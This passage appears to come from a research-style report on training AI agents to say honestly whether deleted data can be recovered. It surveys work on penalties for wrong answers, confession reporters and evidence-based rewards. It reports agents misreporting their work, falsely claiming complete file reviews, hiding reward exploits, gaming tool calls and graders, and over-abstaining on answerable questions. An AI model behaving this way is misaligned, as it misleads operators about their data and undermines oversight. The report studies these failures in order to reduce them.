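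Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct claim earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong claim loses *k* points. An agent that is right with probability *c* scores *c* − *k*(1 − *c*) on average by making the claim. This is better than saying "I don't know" only if *c* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. They would state this confidence threshold in the model's instructions.

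An agent can usually guess, abstain or check. Suppose a check deducts 0.1 points and always reveals the truth, and the agent is 95% sure of its answer before checking.

| What the agent does | No penalty | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim without checking | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Checks, then makes the correct claim | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Checking wastes points without the penalty but is clearly the best choice with it. A check that lowers the score by *x* is worthwhile when the agent's confidence is below 1 − *x*/(1 + *k*), which here is 90% without the penalty and 99% with it. An agent that was only 80% sure would check under either rule. The penalty matters for agents that are confident without having looked, as the Replit agent seems to have been.

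"I don't know" is never the best answer in this example, because an easy and conclusive check is available, but it becomes the best answer when the checks are inconclusive. In the earlier example, where an empty listing left a 48% chance that a copy existed, answering "lost" would earn an average of 0.52 points without the penalty and −3.8 with it.

### Setting the penalties

The two errors can deserve different penalties because they do operators different amounts of harm. In the shop's case, a false report of loss could lead to 40 hours of unnecessary rebuilding, and a false assurance could lead the operator to wipe a volume holding 200 hours of work. At one point per ten hours, the penalties would be 4 and 20, so the agent would need to be 80% sure to say "lost" and about 95% sure to say "recoverable". If the only copy expires tonight, though, a false report of loss could lead the operator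 to lose all the data, so the penalties should depend on the scenario.

Bottman and Oblomkov found in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) that unequal rewards can teach a model to favour one answer. In one of their experiments, small models judged whether short programs were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that it claimed would make the program fail, which software then tested. Or it could answer "correct" and receive a fixed reward without any check.

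A successful restore proves that data are recoverable, but nothing comparable proves that they are lost. If developers trained an agent on real incidents and rewarded it for answering "lost" whenever nobody had managed to restore the data, the agent could earn that reward by giving up on recoverable data.

Let *b* be the reward for an unchecked answer, *r* the reward for a proven one, and *p* the share of attempted proofs that succeed. An attempt earns *pr* on average, so the model should keep attempting proofs if *pr* is greater than *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven settings. Whenever *pr* was greater than *b*, the model was still giving honest answers at the end of training, although they sometimes became much rarer along the way. If an agent's restore attempts succeed in 70% of recoverable cases, a proven recovery should earn at least 1.43 times as much as an unchecked answer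 of "lost".

Raising the reward much further, until *pr*/*b* was 3, made both code models call about half of the correct programs buggy. An agent rewarded too much for saying "recoverable" might similarly promise to restore data that are gone. Developers can avoid much of this by training agents in simulated systems, where they know whether the data can be recovered and can directly penalise agents for wrongly saying "lost".

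Even with well-chosen penalties, a reward based only on whether a claim is true also rewards lucky guesses. Suppose that a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 9, that 95% of the deletions in training are recoverable, and that a conclusive check requires a slow restore, which deducts 0.6 points. An agent that always says "recoverable" without checking then averages 0.5 points, while one that always checks averages 0.4. If training instead used paired systems, where only one of each pair has a usable copy, always guessing "recoverable" would average −4 points. Guessing would then be a bad policy, but half of the guesses would still be true and earn the full point.

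A better rule would give the point only if the claim is true and a result in the tool log supports it. It should also not penalize an agent that accurately reports an empty listing when the provider has a copy.

### Learning from examples

The simplest training method is to train the model on transcripts in which an agent behaves well. For the shop, a transcript might show an operator asking about the orders, and the agent listing the backups, opening the newest one and saying what it had not yet tested. Many of the transcripts would need to show the check failing or finding nothing, or the model might learn that backups can always be found.

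A small number of training examples can have a wide effect. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the assistant answered a school-level question and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers were right and half were wrong. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with instructions it was told to keep confidential, such as to book only expensive American Airlines flights.

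Before the training, the model never admitted to a secret objective when questioned. Afterwards it nearly always did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. The F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives that the questioning found with the share of its findings that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98.

The model had its secret instructions in its context throughout, so the training taught it to disclose something it had been told. The agent in the Replit incident admitted its deletion, although Li and colleagues give the incident as an example of an agent lying about one. Training that agent to disclose what it knew would not have taught it that the rollback worked.

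A model trained on examples can also learn the wording without the behaviour, so that it writes "I checked the backups" when it hasn't, because that sentence appeared in the examples. Reinforcement learning can in principle correct this, because it scores what the model does.

### Letting a restore settle the score

For reinforcement learning, developers would need many simulated systems with deleted data. After the agent answers, software would try to restore the data and score the answer by whether it matched the result. The software would use a copy of the system saved at the moment of the answer, so an agent couldn't earn points by saying "lost" and then deleting the last backup.

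There appears to be no published training experiment of this kind, but related experiments show how much scoring affects whether a model admits it doesn't know. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two reward schemes for question answering. One gave −1 for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, and the model quickly almost stopped saying "I don't know". The other gave 0 for "I don't know", and the model kept saying it. The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't favour "I don't know" over a wrong answer when both score the same.

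When training rewards only success at the task, whether a model admits its failures depends largely on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that already tended to admit its failures. They ran the same training on it 20 times, using arithmetic puzzles and rewarding correct solutions but not admissions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly alters rounding, moved the share of failures admitted from 19% to 85%.

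Rewarding a model for admitting that it doesn't know can help, but only if it sometimes does so already, because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen behaviour that never appears in the model's attempts. A model that never answers "unknown" would first need examples of that answer.

Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on puzzles it failed. This roughly halved the variation between runs of the small model, but the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the share of failures that the model falsely reported as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and it solved slightly more puzzles.

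In a side experiment, they taught a model to say "Thanks for the question." When the training examples did not specify when to say it, the phrase's frequency after further training ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When the examples tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, the model still followed the rule perfectly after further training in 19 of 20 runs. A rule such as "after any deletion, list the copies and fill in the report" may therefore survive further training better than a general tendency to be careful.

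Training models to reason at length seems to make them worse at saying "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models abstained less well than the models they came from, even on subjects such as mathematics that the reasoning training had covered. Giving one model more time to reason made its answers more accurate but left abstention unchanged or worse. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar gap and also traced it to the reasoning training. The models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. The paper proposes rewarding shorter reasoning. An agent reasoning about a backup it hasn't seen has the same problem, since further thought gives it no new information about the disk.

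### Rewarding the use of evidence

Rewarding an agent for running a backup listing teaches it to run the listing, but it may then ignore the result. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. They saw it in research agents, which search several sources before answering a question. Agents rewarded only for correct formatting and correct answers came to overuse a few tools, and their reasoning often did not depend on what the tools returned.

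Their alternative has three parts. After each search, the agent must say whether the results were helpful and cite the passages it used, and it gains or loses a point depending on whether the citations are valid. The software then replaces a cited passage with unrelated text and measures whether the agent becomes less confident that the results were helpful, as it should if it was relying on that passage. Finally, another model judges whether the cited passages support the answer. As training goes on, the reward depends more on whether the answer is correct.

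In the shop's case, the software could replace a listing that shows a 2 GB backup with one that shows an empty file. An agent that still said the data was recoverable would lose points.

Ma and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, first on examples written by GPT-5 and then with reinforcement learning. On one set of questions, a judge accepted 45.5% of the model's answers after the first stage and 67.2% after the second. This suggests that the model learned the format better than the skill from imitating the examples.

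The trained agent also did well with an unfamiliar tool. On one set of medical questions, with a biomedical search tool it had never used in training, it scored 45.6, while the best comparison agent scored 38.9. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the scores to 43.9 and 31.8. This is encouraging for agents that have to use a new hosting provider's commands, but the new tool was still a search tool, and the scores measure only correct answers. Ma and colleagues also deliberately left out tools that run code, which an agent needs to restore a database.

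Their test also rewards agents for responding to evidence whether or not it is true. When an agent called the results unhelpful, the software inserted an invented passage that looked relevant, then rewarded the agent for becoming more confident that the results were helpful. A false backup listing could also look relevant, so training with this kind of reward would still require a restore to check whether the data can be recovered.

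### A separate honest report

If one score covers both the repair and the report on it, an agent that failed to restore the lost data might earn more by hiding the failure. Developers could instead ask for a second report after the task and score it only for honesty. OpenAI took this approach in its 2025 work on "confessions", as described in *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's models wrote a confession after the main answer and were rewarded for honesty separately from the task. The paper reports that the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

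Dietz and colleagues go further and put the reporter in a separate set of parameters that software switches on only after the main answer, so training the reporter can't change how the agent does its work. They used 28,321 examples covering 11 kinds of misconduct, such as flattery and made-up statistics.

The researchers tested the method on a version of the Llama 3.3 model that others had trained to exploit fictional flaws in its scoring and to deny doing so. Without the extra training, the model never admitted to exploiting them. The best reporter flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a flaw and wrongly flagged 4.7% of clean ones. An ordinary Llama model that read the same responses caught 46.1%, so the reporter seems to have used information inside the model that was not in the text. But the researchers trained each design only once and reported results for the best of several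 ways of asking.

A second report can reveal that the agent skipped a check, misread a listing, or knew of a copy and denied it. But if the agent never asked the provider whether it has a copy, the report can't settle that question. If the agent confabulated its first answer, an honest second report can add only that the agent hadn't looked.

### Reports by the newest models

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how honestly current agents describe their own work. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a payment service's code, and to report what they had covered. Software checked whether each agent had seen at least one line unique to each file. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent had missed at least one file entirely. In 53% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed its review was complete,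 and in another 27% it did not mention the gap.

The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user in one of these ways ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in everyday work.

OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, so it began training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change and found that 94% of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading. The training therefore didn't solve the problem for long file reviews. It may still have helped, but nobody knows how these models would have behaved without it.

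Results from Anthropic's own tests look much better. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, summarises the system card (the developer's published test report) for Claude Fable 5. In one test it describes, a model sums up a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. Yet in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, about 75% of Fable 5's incomplete reviews were misleading.

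A likely reason for the gap is that a failing test adds an error message to the model's context, while an unread file adds nothing. A backup the model hasn't seen also adds nothing, so the file reviews probably better predict how a model will report on lost data.

Newer models also seem to invent tool results less often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, covers prompts that required a tool the model didn't have. Earlier models often made up commands and results, as if they had queried a real database. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything in 26.0% of cases and Mythos Preview in 84.8%. The notes don't identify which part of Mythos Preview's training made the difference.

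Improving an agent's honesty may make it worse in other ways. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on another system card, reports that the model was more honest in agent work but somewhat less resistant to malicious instructions hidden in text. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic removed some training on such attacks because that training encouraged dishonesty.

These studies concern honesty in general, and none trained or tested a model on judging whether deleted data could be restored. They show that training can make models admit mistakes, disclose instructions, abstain more often and rely more on search results. Those behaviors are not enough for an agent that has to find out what copies exist on an unfamiliar system.

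### Side effects and what might limit them

The most obvious side effect of this training is an agent that answers "unknown" to everything. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models that had extra training in abstention. After the training, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly abstained on 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36%, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Without the training, the same model correctly answered 43% of the answerable questions that the trained version declined. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Such an agent would tell its operator "unknown" about many backups that it could have found.

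Other methods seem to reduce accuracy less. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the reward based on how much the model's attempts at the same question agree. Accuracy stayed at its original level, but their method beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports more abstention with little change in accuracy on answerable questions.

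Agreement between attempts could be misleading after a deletion, because a model that relies on the same general knowledge each time can repeat the same wrong answer. Developers could instead penalize an agent for answering "unknown" when it skipped a permitted check that would have shown whether the data could be recovered.

If training penalizes wrong claims heavily, an agent may also check far too much, for example by restoring a huge database to answer a question about one table. Penalizing each check according to its time and risk would discourage this. *EG-GRPO* (2026), a training method for search agents, rewards a piece of evidence only the first time the agent finds it, so the agent gains nothing by repeating a search. That rule would need an exception for backups, because a copy listed an hour ago may have expired.

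Rewarding agents for citing evidence can produce citations that don't support their claims. In the formula used by *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), 60% of the citation reward depends on whether the cited text supports the claim and 40% on format, so a well-formatted but irrelevant citation could still earn part of the reward. *CARE-3D* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, instead compares how likely the model is to give the correct answer with and without the evidence. Under this method, an agent that cited a listing of the wrong database would earn little, because removing the listing would hardly change the likelihood of a correct answer.

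Agents can also learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. Confident wording swayed the language-model judges that Advani tested, and long, complex sequences of actions also swayed them in one benchmark. An agent trained on such judges' scores could learn to sound certain and run impressive but pointless commands. Wording has less influence on a score based on a restore and the tool log, but the agent should not have permission to edit either.

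A flawed reward might even turn confabulation into something closer to deception. In one of their settings, Bottman and Oblomkov trained models until they stopped giving the honest answer. A simple program fitted before that training could still read the correct answer from the models' internal activity. If the same happened with lost data, an agent could have internal signs that a backup was usable and still say "lost" because that answer had received more reward.

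### An experiment that could answer the question

In a direct experiment, researchers would first give one model enough examples that it sometimes checks, sometimes guesses and sometimes says "unknown". They would then train four versions of it by reinforcement learning in paired systems with deleted files and PostgreSQL tables. The first would earn points only for true claims, and the second would also lose points for false ones. The third would have the same penalties but earn points only for claims that the log supports. The fourth would do the same task as the second and write a separate report scored for honesty.

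Each version needs several training runs. If error rates varied between runs as much as admissions did in Feng and colleagues' small models, five runs per version would reliably detect only differences of about 24 percentage points or more, and twenty runs would detect differences of about 12 or more.

The final test should use an invented hosting company with its own commands, documentation and rules about how long it keeps deleted data. Some rules should contradict common practice, so that an agent relying on general knowledge gets the wrong answer. In some pairs, only the company's simulated support staff should know whether a copy exists, and sometimes they should not reply.

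Researchers would compare the versions on false reports of loss, false assurances, unsupported claims, abstentions and time spent on checks. They should also test whether each version can still do its ordinary work. If the third version makes fewer false reports of loss and fewer false assurances at the invented company, without saying "unknown" more often when a permitted check would have given the answer, training has taught it to look for evidence. If it does well only on PostgreSQL, it has probably only learned a set of commands.

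The comparison should include the starting model, without reinforcement learning, in a harness that requires a report with fixed fields and checks the report against the log. If this setup does as well as the trained models, operators can get the same accuracy without waiting for developers to retrain.
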